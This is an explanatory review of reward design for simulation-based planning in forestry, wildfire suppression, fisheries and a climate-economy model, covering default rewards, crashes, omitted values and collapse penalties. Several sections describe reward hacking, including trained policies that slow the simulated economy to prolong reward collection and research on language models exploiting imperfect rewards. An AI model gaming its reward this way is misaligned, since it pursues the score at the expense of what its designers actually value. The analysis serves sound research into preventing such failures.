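The question about stakeholders concerns value, and the question about extreme changes of state concerns the model. Comparing the risk of catastrophe requires both a model that produces catastrophes at the right rate and a decision about which outcomes count as catastrophes. It is easier to get a reluctant modeller to list those outcomes than to price them.

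Outliers receive special attention because a search tries many policies before it finds a good one, and any of them may push the model into more extreme and less plausible states. A rare event with a large reward can also influence the final policy. The questions bring back some of the human inspection that automated planning removes, but a person will find an error only if the displays show it.

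### Five rewards and four groups of stakeholders

In the 2017 study that used SMAC to search for suppression rules, McGregor and colleagues modelled part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon over 100 years. They divided the landscape into about a million squares, each with 13 variables. The reward had five components:

- *Suppression* counted the cost of fighting fires.
- *Timber* counted the volume harvested.
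- *Ecology* penalised the squared difference between the vegetation and an official restoration target.
- *Air quality* subtracted a penalty for each day of smoke.
- *Recreation* penalised the squared difference from the vegetation that hikers and campers prefer, which is old, widely spaced ponderosa pine.

The researchers combined these components in four ways to represent different interests. The "timber" group counted the harvest and the cost of protecting it. The "home owner" group counted air quality and recreation. The "politics" group approximated a decision-maker who does not pay for firefighting. The "composite" reward was an unweighted sum of all the costs and revenues. The researchers note that timber sales and firefighting have market prices, so there is only one defensible way to score them, but air, water, ecology and recreation have no market price and could be scored in many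 ways.

When the reward had only one component, the best policy tended to be to suppress either every fire or none. When the reward had several, the best policy still treated most fires the same way but made exceptions. The best policies for the timber and politics groups let most fires burn, because this increased harvests for the timber group and brought the vegetation closer to the restoration target for the politics group. The best policy for the composite reward was very similar. For home owners, the best policy suppressed about 80 per cent of fires and let the rest burn, since smoke counted against burning but occasional fires improved the forest for recreation.

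All five reward components assign a finite score to a landscape that has burned completely. Two of them measure distance from a target, so their loss stops growing once no trees are left. None counts burned houses. Even the home owners' reward would score a fire that destroyed a town only as some smoky days and a change in the vegetation. Fires can spread beyond a national forest, even though there may be few houses inside it. The researchers wanted stakeholders to change the rewards and see the results, and hoped this would reveal what was missing.

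### A fast substitute for a slow simulator

Simulating one century could take up to seven hours, so scoring a policy on 30 histories could take nearly nine days. That was far too slow for a search that tests ten policies per round, so the team built a *surrogate*, a fast program that imitates the full simulator. *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works.

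They first ran the full simulator once for each of 360 "seed" policies, which decided whether to fight a fire from the dryness of the fuel and the date. At each fire, they stored the landscape, the weather, and the outcome and reward of both possible actions. To simulate a new policy, the surrogate finds the stored landscape that most resembles the current one. It takes the weather stored with that landscape, uses the policy to decide whether to fight the fire, and looks up the outcome of that choice. It then repeats the process from the new landscape, without using any record twice.

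The surrogate compares landscapes by a few summary measures, such as canopy height, stand density and the amount of heavy fuel. The comparison can omit weather because neither the policy nor the state of the forest affects it. Having fewer variables to match makes close matches much easier to find.

A theorem limits the error in the average return if the model and the reward change smoothly with the landscape:

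$$|\hat{V} - V| \le C\,\alpha, \qquad C = L_R\left[\,h + (h-1)L_f + (h-2)L_f^{2} + \dots + L_f^{\,h-1}\right]$$

Here $\hat V$ is the surrogate's expected estimate, $V$ is the full simulator's true average, and $h$ is the number of steps. The constants $L_R$ and $L_f$ limit how much a small difference between two landscapes can change the next reward and the next landscape, respectively. The quantity $\alpha$ measures the gaps in the database. With $n$ histories of $h$ steps, it is the largest distance from any possible landscape to its $nh$-th nearest stored one.

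The limit is weak over long periods. For 100 steps, $C$ is 5,050 times $L_R$ if $L_f = 1$, and about 1.5 million times $L_R$ if $L_f = 1.1$. The gaps are also large because the database does not cover every state and action. The earlier analysis behind the theorem assumes full coverage, which the forest study describes as impossible for its forest. The study concentrated instead on states that future policies were likely to enter.

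This makes the surrogate least informative about new kinds of disaster. All its landscapes and rewards come from the stored records, so it can't show a forest in worse condition than those the full simulator produced while building the database. The seed policies covered wide ranges of dryness and dates, and probably included some close to fighting every fire or none. If a policy ruined the forest in some other way, it would still appear to end in the nearest recorded landscape.

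The team tested the surrogate on policies unlike the seeds. One was to fight fires only in the top half of the map, and another was to start fighting them once fuel had built up on 30 per cent of the landscape. With enough records, the surrogate reproduced the medians of 20 variables well, including burned area and timber loss. For the map-based policy, an older version that also matched on weather did not become more accurate with more records. Even a surrogate that gets every median right could miss a disaster that occurs in one history out of twenty, because a median describes only the middle of the distribution.

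McGregor and colleagues then ran the best policy for each group at least 50 times on the full simulator. The surrogate's estimates were all too high. The researchers had expected this, because a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one that is high partly by luck. But every estimate fell within the interquartile range (the middle half) of the full simulator's returns, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the surrogate was accurate.

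This test is fairly loose. If returns follow a bell curve, the middle half extends 0.67 standard deviations either side of the mean, while the average of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations. An estimate could therefore be more than four standard errors too high and still pass. Fifty runs are also few for detecting rare disasters, since an outcome with a 1 per cent chance per history has a 61 per cent chance of never appearing. According to the paper, 50 runs were generally too few to tell which policy was best. The policy from the search was clearly better than the others only for home owners.

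The check also compares the surrogate only with the full simulator, so it measures the error the surrogate adds but not the full simulator's own errors in predicting real fires.

### Collapse in recent fishery, ecosystem and fire models

A harvesting rule that looks sensible in each period can exhaust a fishery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a test in which a fishing fleet maximises each period's profit, $ph - (c/2)h^2$, where $h$ is the harvest, $p$ the price and $c$ a cost factor. Profit is highest at a harvest of $p/c$, however many fish there are, as long as the fleet can catch that many. The stock fell to zero within about 15 steps, whereas a small constant harvest did not exhaust the fishery. The researchers wrote the profit-maximising rule by hand as a comparison, rather than finding it through a search.

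In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), several AI agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. If fewer than 100 remain after a harvest, the simulation ends and all later rewards are zero. If twenty agents each took the maximum of 100 fish, 1,000 would remain after the first round. These would grow to 1,200, and the agents would take them all in the second round. Because the zero-reward rule sets the value of collapse, the designers did not have to decide what the loss of a fishery is worth to anyone.

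*Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (2025) uses a learning algorithm that adjusts the behaviour of one of three competing species to make that species more abundant, with a reward of −1 if the whole ecosystem dies out. The researchers chose this over a reward based on population alone because it penalises settings with a substantial risk of extinction. In *Robust valuation and optimal harvesting of forestry resources*, Agarwal, Ewald and Zou (2025) treat catastrophes as random events in an economic model that determines the value of a forest lease. Their method also allows for uncertainty about the model's parameters, which addresses part of the prediction problem, but the lease value measures only what the forest is worth to the leaseholder.

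*JaxWildfire* (Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) calls the slowness of current wildfire simulators a severe limit on training and presents a simulator that runs 6 to 35 times faster than existing software. That speedup would cut a seven-hour run to between 12 and 70 minutes, which would reduce the need for a surrogate.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) uses a much simpler reward than the Oregon ones. Eight simulated crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a fire on a grid of 4,096 squares, and their shared reward at each step is the negative of the area newly burned. Losing the last unburned square is penalized no more than losing the first. The reward gives no credit for any benefit of burning, so letting a fire run can never improve the score. In the Oregon simulator, which followed the forest for decades after each fire, letting the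 fire run came out best.

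## What an unspecified reward becomes by default

When a simulation reaches a state whose reward nobody has specified, the program still assigns one. That reward may come from a variable that starts at zero, a rule that stops the simulation, an error handler, or a formula written for ordinary years. Any of these can change which policy the search picks.

### Zero rewards and early endings

Zero is the simplest default, and its effect depends on the rewards around it. A year with zero reward is worse than an ordinary year if ordinary years have a reward of 5, but better if they have a reward of -4.

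Many simulations also stop when the state becomes extreme, which sets every later reward to zero. For example, if a plan covers three years without discounting and a collapse stops the run at the end of the first year, the second and third years each contribute a reward of zero.

| Ordinary yearly reward | What happens | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Forest survives | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
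| Positive | Collapse | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Negative | Forest survives | −4 | −4 | −4 | −12 |
| Negative | Collapse | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

When rewards are positive, collapse lowers the total by 10, so the search moves away from it. The search moves towards collapse when rewards are negative, because collapse then raises the total by 8, which outweighs even an extra penalty of 7 for felling the forest in the first year.

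The second case is the first with 9 subtracted from each simulated year. Fixed costs cancel out only when all runs have the same length. The subtraction takes 27 from a full run but only 9 from one that stops after a year, so fixed costs can make collapse attractive. In the small forest that Crowley and colleagues simulated in 2009, the best plans returned no more than about −4 million. If their simulator had stopped each run when the last tree fell, a policy of felling everything in the first year at a loss of 3 million would have beaten them all.

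Positive rewards don't always prevent this. If selling every tree brings in 20 in the first year, the run that ends there scores higher than the 15 from careful management. The end of the planning period has a similar effect, because every later year counts as zero. A policy that fells the forest in the final year collects the revenue, and the simulation stops before the consequences appear.

### Crossing a boundary in a climate model

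Researchers have compared several such rules in the AYS model, a set of three equations for the world's climate and economy. Its variables are excess carbon in the atmosphere ($A$), yearly economic output ($Y$) and a stock of knowledge about renewable energy ($S$). Each year a policy can make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, halve the basic rate of economic growth, do both, or do neither. Carbon must stay below a boundary of 345 gigatonnes, and output must stay above a boundary of 40 trillion dollars a year.

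The simulated world tends towards one of two end points. At the "green" one, renewables supply the energy and output grows for ever. At the "black" one, there are no renewables and output stagnates. The equation for output shows why:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \beta Y - \theta A Y$$

The basic growth rate $\beta$ is 3 per cent a year, and $\theta A$ is the damage from carbon. Growth stops when $A = \beta/\theta$, which is 350 gigatonnes, slightly over the carbon boundary. Halving $\beta$ permanently would bring carbon down to 175 gigatonnes, but by the model's equations it would also leave output at about 24 trillion dollars, below the output boundary. So without renewables, a policy can stay within both boundaries only by switching measures on and off indefinitely.

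In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) first tried a "survival" reward of 1 for each year inside the boundaries and 0 otherwise, and ended the run if a boundary was crossed. Some of the resulting policies led to the green end point. Others settled close to the boundaries with no renewable knowledge, where no policy could reach the green end point any longer. Both outcomes earn 1 a year, so the reward does not distinguish between them. When Strnad and colleagues rewarded distance from the boundaries instead, the policies always led to the green end point after enough training.

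Staying inside the boundaries is a means to a sustainable future, but the survival reward is given only for staying inside. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes it optimal to stay at that goal forever. The final goal has a far larger reward, but after reaching it the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward.

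Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, kept the rule that a crossing gives zero and ends the run, and compared three rewards:

- The *distance reward* is the squared distance from a point where the boundaries meet.
- The *policy-cost reward* is the same, but halved in any year with one measure in force and quartered in any year with both.
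- The *plain reward* is +1 for reaching the green end point, −1 for crossing a boundary and 0 otherwise.

They trained four learning algorithms on each. DQN and DuelDDQN estimate the value of each action and reuse stored experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The thesis behind the paper, *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf, 2022), gives the share of training runs that reached the green end point.

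| Reward | DQN | DuelDDQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 59% | 65% | 12% | 60% |
| Policy cost | 49% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain | 43% | 24% | 0% | 2% |

With the distance reward, every year inside the boundaries earned something, so stopping a run when it crossed a boundary was a deterrent. Runs that crossed a boundary returned 15 to 80, runs that ended at the black point about 100, and runs that ended at the green point 400 to 750. As with the simulated fishing lake, nobody had to decide how bad a crossing was, but the rule still imposed an implicit penalty equal to the reward that the run would have earned afterwards.

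As a side effect of this reward, the trained policies slowed the economy late in a run, when the green end point was within reach. Wolf suggests that this let them collect rewards for longer, since a run also stopped on reaching the green end point. Both research teams had tried to remove that incentive by adding an estimate of the future rewards on arrival. But slower growth also kept the simulated world further from the carbon boundary, which raised each year's reward.

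Under the policy-cost reward, A2C and PPO learned never to intervene, and none of their runs reached the green end point. The reward penalized a measure immediately, but the benefit came decades later. Wolf thinks these algorithms explored too little to find that benefit.

The plain reward gives disaster −1 and leaves everything the designers did not mention, including stagnation, at zero. A2C and PPO tended towards the black end point under this reward. A2C never reached the green end point, and its average reward was about −0.5, so roughly half its later runs must have crossed a boundary while the rest finished at zero. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a late disaster. At Wolf's discount factor of 0.99, a crossing in year 100 counts as only −0.37.

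The plain reward may partly explain the poor results, but Wolf had tuned the algorithms' settings for the distance reward and did not retune them. Each result also comes from only three random seeds. From some starting states, crossing the carbon boundary may have been unavoidable. Nearly every trained policy crossed it from states with high carbon and high output, and the two DQN algorithms failed from the same states. If no policy can avoid crossing, the reward can only rank policies that all cross, and discounting makes the plain reward favour the one that crosses latest.

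### Simulations that crash

In the AYS experiments, the researchers chose when a run should stop. Other runs stop because the simulator fails. *srMO-BO-3GP* (2020), a paper on engineering design, lists failed meshes (the grids that divide up a simulated object), numerical instability and divergence among the causes. It notes that engineers learn of these errors only after starting the simulation. A forest simulator that calculates average tree age by dividing by the number of trees would fail once no trees were left.

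*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) calls a requirement a *hidden constraint* if the problem description given to the search program does not state it. For example, a simulator that takes the logarithm of its input works only for positive inputs. If the description includes this condition, the program can avoid invalid inputs without running the simulator. Otherwise, the program can detect the condition only through failed runs. A documented error code also makes a constraint known, because it identifies what went wrong.

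Planners commonly either discard a failed run or give it a very bad score. Suppose that policy A returns 10 in all of 100 runs, while policy B returns 12 in 80 runs and crashes in 20. If the planner discards the crashed runs, B averages 12 and wins. If each crash counts as −50, B averages −0.4 and loses. Discarding is misleading if the crashes happen when the forest dies, because it removes exactly the runs in which B did worst. When crashes are discarded, a policy that crashes every time gets no score, so it can't win, but the search also gets no information to steer it away from similar policies.

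If B's crashes come from a numerical fault unrelated to the forest, the bad score can instead make the search reject the better policy. The wildfire researchers who built MDPVIS found a probable division by zero in their own search program, so such faults do occur in planning software. Separate error codes for "no trees left" and "the calculation did not converge" would let a planner treat the two differently.

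A third option is to estimate the missing score. According to Le Digabel and Wild, the program SNOBFIT gives a failed point an artificial value based on the values of nearby points. This is sensible for a numerical fault in the middle of an ordinary region, but at the edge of a collapse the estimate is likely to be too optimistic, because the nearby points with scores are the ones where the forest survived.

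A very large penalty can also hide differences between policies. *solar* (2024), a simulator of a solar power plant for testing search programs, returns $10^{20}$ for some outputs when a run violates a hidden constraint. This is a very bad score because search programs for engineering problems usually minimise. But near $10^{20}$, numbers in standard double precision are 16,384 apart, so if a planner adds this value to 29 ordinary scores of around 10, the ordinary scores are lost to rounding. Two policies with one crash each then get the same total, however well they did otherwise. The simulator may also return normal-looking values for some outputs of a failed run, and a planner that checks only those outputs could treat the run as a success.

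Le Digabel and Wild also distinguish *relaxable* from *unrelaxable* constraints. A simulation can violate a relaxable constraint, such as a budget, and still produce reliable outputs, but its outputs are meaningless if it violates an unrelaxable one. A permanent harvest of zero is like a violated relaxable constraint, because the forecast is sound and only its value is in doubt. If an unrelaxable constraint were violated, a better reward function would not help, because the forecast itself would be meaningless.

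### Formulas outside their range

A violation can also pass unnoticed when the program returns an ordinary number. The earliest published example of a hidden constraint that Le Digabel and Wild know of is a 1967 condenser design problem. The equations were valid only if the Reynolds number, a measure of how a fluid flows, was high enough, so the engineers had to check it after evaluating each design. Without that check, the equations would presumably still have produced a result.

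Rewards have the same problem. A forester who calculates revenue by multiplying the volume sold by 50 dollars per cubic metre may be quite accurate for a yearly harvest of 30,000 cubic metres. If a policy sells five million cubic metres in one year, the formula returns 250 million dollars, because it applies the same price to any volume. The local mills couldn't saw that much timber, and the price would surely fall, but the formula includes neither fact. The earlier example, in which selling every tree beat normal management, used a formula like this.

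The condenser engineers could state the range in which their equations hold as one number. Foresters could likewise record the range of harvests for which their price holds, and have the program report any policy that goes outside it. This would reveal the problem, but the foresters would still have to decide what the reward should be outside that range.

### Leaving out something of value

An attribute left out of a reward formula has a weight of zero in every state. Standing trees were left out of the reward that led to the depletion of Crowley and Poole's forest.

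*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a robot fully optimises an incomplete reward. In its model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, such as timber and wildlife habitat, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the robot a reward that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the robot keeps increasing that reward as far as the constraint allows.

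Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one of them were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. That would increase the reward, so the state could not have been final.

The result is not always a disaster. Suppose a company divides 100 hectares between timber, $T$, and habitat, $H$, and people's utility is $\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{H}$. It starts with 10 hectares of timber and 90 of habitat, for a utility of 12.6. If the reward counts only timber, the search converts habitat to timber one hectare at a time. Utility rises to 14.1 at an even split, falls back to 12.6 when 10 hectares of habitat remain, and ends at 10 when none remain. The reward rises with every hectare converted, so it can't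 be used to tell when to stop.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or worse than $u$. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough minimum. Optimisation then eventually takes utility below $u$, whichever $J$ attributes the designer chose. In the forest example, habitat can't fall below zero hectares, so utility stops falling at 10. If the omitted attribute could get far worse, the loss could be much larger.

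The theorems assume that attributes compete, but some real objectives support each other, as timber harvests and restoration did in the Oregon wildfire study. The model also assumes that the person has a utility for every state and that the robot's actions have the effects the robot expects. It therefore covers designers who fail to write down something they value, but not modellers who refuse to value a state or simulators that predict badly.

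### Remedies for omitted attributes

One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the reward is then a gain in utility, if the reward scores the included attributes correctly. Forest reserves do this for particular pieces of land. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard, and an attribute that nobody has thought of is the most likely to be left unprotected.

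Another remedy is for a person to revise the reward at regular intervals. This fails if the robot can waste resources, because it could destroy much of the habitat for a tiny gain in timber before the first review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only to gain more of an included one. The person includes the $J$ attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the extra utility per unit of resource used. In the forest example, the sensitivity of timber is $1/(2\sqrt{T})$, which is 0.16 at the start, compared with 0.05 for habitat, so rewarding timber is right at first. The sensitivities are equal at 50 hectares each, where the person should stop the conversion. Reviews must be frequent relative to the speed of change.

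The two remedies can also work together. If each new reward covers only the most and least sensitive attributes while the rest stay fixed, the process converges to the best possible state, given some further assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$.

Forest planners can hold such reviews in the simulator, before any trees are felled, but they still have to know which attributes to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a way to find clues in demonstrations of a task. If a feature hardly varies between demonstrations, the demonstrator was probably controlling it. If it varies widely, either the demonstrator did not care about it or the demonstrations provide little evidence of its importance. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses this test to focus questions to people on the uncertain features. Applied to company records, the test would probably show that foresters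 care about keeping some forest, since no company in the records would have felled all of it. It couldn't show how much they care, because the records would contain no case in which they gave up the forest for something else.

### Recent extensions of the theorem

In the forest example, utility has a single peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for language models. Under fairly general conditions, as optimisation of an imperfect reward gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. If that turning point is a peak, a planner who can occasionally measure the true reward could stop near it.

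*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI system that has partly absorbed its designers' goals. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the evaluation score drives the system's behaviour. An attribute that the score omits keeps a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its true weight, so the system neglects it without necessarily abandoning it. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and equal weights, the forest example would end with 80 hectares of timber and 20 of habitat, for a utility of 13.4. An ordinary policy search optimizes only its score, so $\lambda$ is effectively 1 and no habitat remains. Wang and Huang note that the neglect is milder when omitted attributes improve along with measured ones. They leave experimental tests of their predictions to future work.

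Designers might hope to avoid the problem by writing a more detailed reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum for how much detail they would need if the optimiser is highly capable and knows exactly how the world works. The number of bits of information that the reward must carry about the designers' true preferences is at least

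$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2 \frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

Here $v$ is the lowest acceptable performance, $q$ is roughly the performance from optimising an arbitrary reward, and $p$ is the greatest average probability with which the optimiser could bring about any one chosen outcome. With $v = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is quite manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that designers would need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

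The formula assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This is too pessimistic for forestry, where a forest with 5 per cent of its trees left is about as bad as one with 6 per cent. A second version of the theorem groups outcomes of equal value, and $p$ then refers to reaching a group. If the optimiser could reach a chosen group with certainty, the minimum in the example would fall to 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping is unlikely to help much in their software example.

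*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) connects the problem of omitted values with that of inaccurate models. It builds on a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues about when a policy change can raise the stated reward while lowering the true one. If the available policies include every small variation around some policy, only stated rewards that rank policies exactly as the true reward does can prevent this, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward. With a finite list of policies, some other rewards also prevent it under mild conditions. The 2026 paper proves a similar impossibility for errors in the planning model, but finds no matching guarantee for finite lists. Limiting the choice to ten harvest plans can therefore allow an imperfect reward that is still safe to optimise, but the theory does not guarantee the same for an imperfect simulator.

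## Choosing a penalty for collapse

How large a penalty for collapse has to be depends on the policies that the search is comparing.

### The break-even penalty

Suppose policy A returns 12 unless it ends in collapse, which has a probability of 0.01, while policy B always returns 10. If collapse scores $-D$, A's expected return is $0.99 \times 12 - 0.01D$, or $11.88 - 0.01D$. This exceeds B's return when $D$ is below 188, the *break-even penalty* at which the two policies score the same. If A's probability of collapse is only 0.001, the break-even penalty rises to 1,988.

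For any penalty $D$, A wins if its probability of collapse is below

$$p^* = \frac{2}{D+12}$$

This is about 0.002 for a penalty of 1,000 and about 0.000002 for a penalty of a million. It never reaches zero, so some risk of collapse remains acceptable under any finite penalty.

The accepted risk also depends on the risky policy's return. If A returned 20 instead of 12, a penalty of 1,000 would accept a probability of collapse of nearly 0.01, about five times as high as before. Because a penalty lets higher returns offset a higher risk of collapse, a planner who wants a fixed maximum probability has to impose it as a separate constraint.

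The right penalty doesn't protect against a wrong forecast. Suppose stakeholders settle on a penalty of 500, which makes A the better choice as long as its probability of collapse is below 0.0039. The simulator estimates that probability at 0.002, so the search chooses A. If the true probability is 0.01, A is worth only 6.88 and B is better. A penalty of 1,000 would have led to B, but the planner would have to guess the size of the simulator's error to know to set it that high, and the penalty would no longer represent how bad anyone thinks collapse is.

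### Placing collapse just below the worst acceptable result

One rule is to score failure slightly below the worst success, which avoids having to decide how bad failure is. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (Bakker, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule in a search for good engineering designs. At each step, a policy decides whether to run a slow simulator or rely on a fast approximation of it. Each slow run lowers the reward by 1, and most of the tests allow at most 50 slow runs.

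Without a penalty, a policy that never ran the slow simulator would get a perfect score of 0, even if it found no good design. Bakker and colleagues therefore add a penalty that brings the total for every failed search to −51, one point below the worst possible score for a success.

This ranks failure last when outcomes are certain, but it can favour policies with a fair amount of risk when they are not. A policy that always succeeds with 11 slow runs scores −11. One that usually succeeds with 10 runs but fails 2 per cent of the time averages −10.82, so it ranks higher. That may be reasonable for a design search, where a failure wastes computing time and the engineer can try again, but it is much less reasonable for a forest. If the worst acceptable return were 5 and collapse scored 4, policy A would rank above policy B with any probability of collapse up to 25 per cent.

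### Asking which risks people would accept

Another approach is to start from an acceptable risk and work back to the penalty. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe how to do this with three outcomes: a gamble that succeeds, a gamble that fails and a safe default. Someone is indifferent between gambling and the default when

$$G_{\text{default}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{failure}}$$

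where $G$ is a return and $q$ is the probability of success. A forester who is indifferent between policies A and B when A's probability of collapse is 0.001 has implicitly set a penalty of 1,988.

The forester doesn't have to name an exact probability. Preferring B when the probability is 0.01 implies a penalty above 188, and preferring A when it is 0.001 implies one below 1,988. More questions can narrow the range. Knox and colleagues also infer rough bounds from what society permits. Americans aged 16 and 17 may drive, but drunk driving is illegal, so the public's tolerance for crashes presumably lies between the crash rates of sober and drunk teenagers.

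Modellers can also check a finished reward against an expert's choices. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 if the reward agrees with the expert on every pair of options and −1 if it disagrees on all of them. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 11 practitioners who tuned the eight reward weights of a moon-landing game. All of them saw an expert's choices between 15 pairs of video clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were small, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Tuning was laborious even with the coefficient, as people who saw it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared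 with 50 times for those who didn't.

Comparisons between single histories can't determine the size of a collapse penalty, because they only rank the histories. Penalties of 188 and 1,988 could get the same coefficient. The 2025 version compares distributions of histories, so it can include choices between policies, such as A and B.

### One step or a gradual slope

A penalty can apply all at once when the forest collapses, or it can grow as collapse approaches. If it applies all at once, a policy that barely avoids collapse scores as well as one that keeps a wide margin. Suppose a model counts a forest as collapsed below 10 per cent of its original volume, and its forecasts can be wrong by three percentage points. A policy that holds the forest at 12 per cent pays no penalty in the simulator, but the real forest could collapse. A penalty that begins at 30 per cent and grows as the volume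 falls would encourage a wider margin.

A drawback of the slope is that it also penalises policies that could keep the forest at 25 per cent indefinitely. Knox and colleagues warn against this kind of *reward shaping*, which rewards behaviour that designers expect to lead to good outcomes, rather than rewarding the outcomes themselves. They were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used it. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Similarly, a penalty on low timber volume could discourage felling infested trees to stop a beetle outbreak.

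Some recent driving rewards combine a bonus for passing safety tests with a graded score. *RefineDrive* (2026) applies three safety tests to each planned route. Every route gets a graded score for its safety margins and for how late any violation occurs, and a route that passes all three tests also gets a bonus and credit for progress. Any route that passes therefore outranks any route that fails, and the graded score still separates narrow failures from serious ones during the search. As with the engineering designs, this guarantees only the order of individual routes.

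The agent in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) learned to drive safely even with an explicit collision penalty of zero. It received no reward after a collision, which acted as an implicit penalty, as in the climate model. Its graded reward also steered it away from risky situations before a crash occurred.

The penalty can also change during training. A car that has barely learned to drive crashes so often that, with a large collision penalty, its best policy is to stay parked, and it may never learn anything else. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A forest search could similarly get stuck on a policy of never cutting. Designers who raise the penalty gradually still need to know its final value.

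### What an escaped wildfire costs

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, published a firefighting reward in October 2026 that sets an explicit price on its worst outcome. A program directs ten simulated aircraft, choosing a tactic for each one every ten minutes. The fires start inside a region measuring 10 by 10 kilometres. One such region copies the setting of the January 2025 Palisades fire in California, and another is a hypothetical site in the Pyrenees. A simulation ends when the fire is out, when 24 hours have passed or when the fire leaves the region. Its score is

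$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{B}{B_{\max}} + \frac{K}{K_{\max}} + \frac{E}{E_{\max}} + \frac{N}{N_{\max}}\right) - X$$

Here $B$ is the burnt area, $K$ its cost in euros, $E$ the emissions and $N$ the number of deaths. Each is divided by the most the region could suffer, so each can lower the score by at most 0.25. $X$ is 1 if the fire escapes and 0 otherwise. An escape therefore lowers the score by as much as all four kinds of damage at their maximum, and no escaped fire can score higher than a contained one. This is the same rule as in the engineering search, except that a tie is possible at zero.

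The formula weighs escapes against deaths in a strange way. The death of a region's entire population would lower the score by 0.25, so one escape counts as much as four times that many deaths. That is 1.2 million deaths in the Palisades (population 300,000) and 40,000 in the Pyrenees (population 10,000). A tactic that reduced the probability of escape by one percentage point would offset 12,000 deaths in the Palisades and 400 in the Pyrenees.

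The formula also implies a price for each death. In the Palisades, 300,000 deaths carry the same weight as €191 billion of damage, or about €640,000 per death. In the Pyrenees, the figure is about €1.75 million. Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million for the value of a statistical life, which agencies use to value small reductions in the risk of death. Çetinkaya and colleagues describe their score as notional, and they probably did not mean to value a life nearly three times as highly in the Pyrenees as in California. The difference arises because the formula divides each kind of damage by a regional maximum.

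A large penalty for escape is sensible because the simulation stops when the fire crosses the boundary, so it never counts the houses and people beyond it. The penalty of 1 has to cover that unmodelled damage as well as the mission's failure. Without it, a quick escape could score better than a long, successful fight.

In practice, the penalty makes containment the main objective. Each fire's score is 1 minus its damage, minus another 1 if it escapes, so the average score equals the share of fires that do not escape minus the average damage. The last column of the table below comes from that subtraction. The table shows each trained policy in the region where it was trained.

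| Region | Policy | Fires that did not escape | Average score | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | Trained | 98.1% | 0.972 | 0.009 |
| Palisades | Random tactics | 87.9% | 0.860 | 0.019 |
| Pyrenees | Trained | 15.5% | 0.017 | 0.138 |
| Pyrenees | Random tactics | 5.5% | −0.122 | 0.177 |

Training raised the average score by 0.112 in the Palisades, of which 0.102 came from fewer escapes. In the Pyrenees, it raised the score by 0.139, of which 0.100 came from fewer escapes. Most fires there escaped under every policy, which Çetinkaya and colleagues attribute to a fleet too small for the task, a limit that a different penalty would not have changed.

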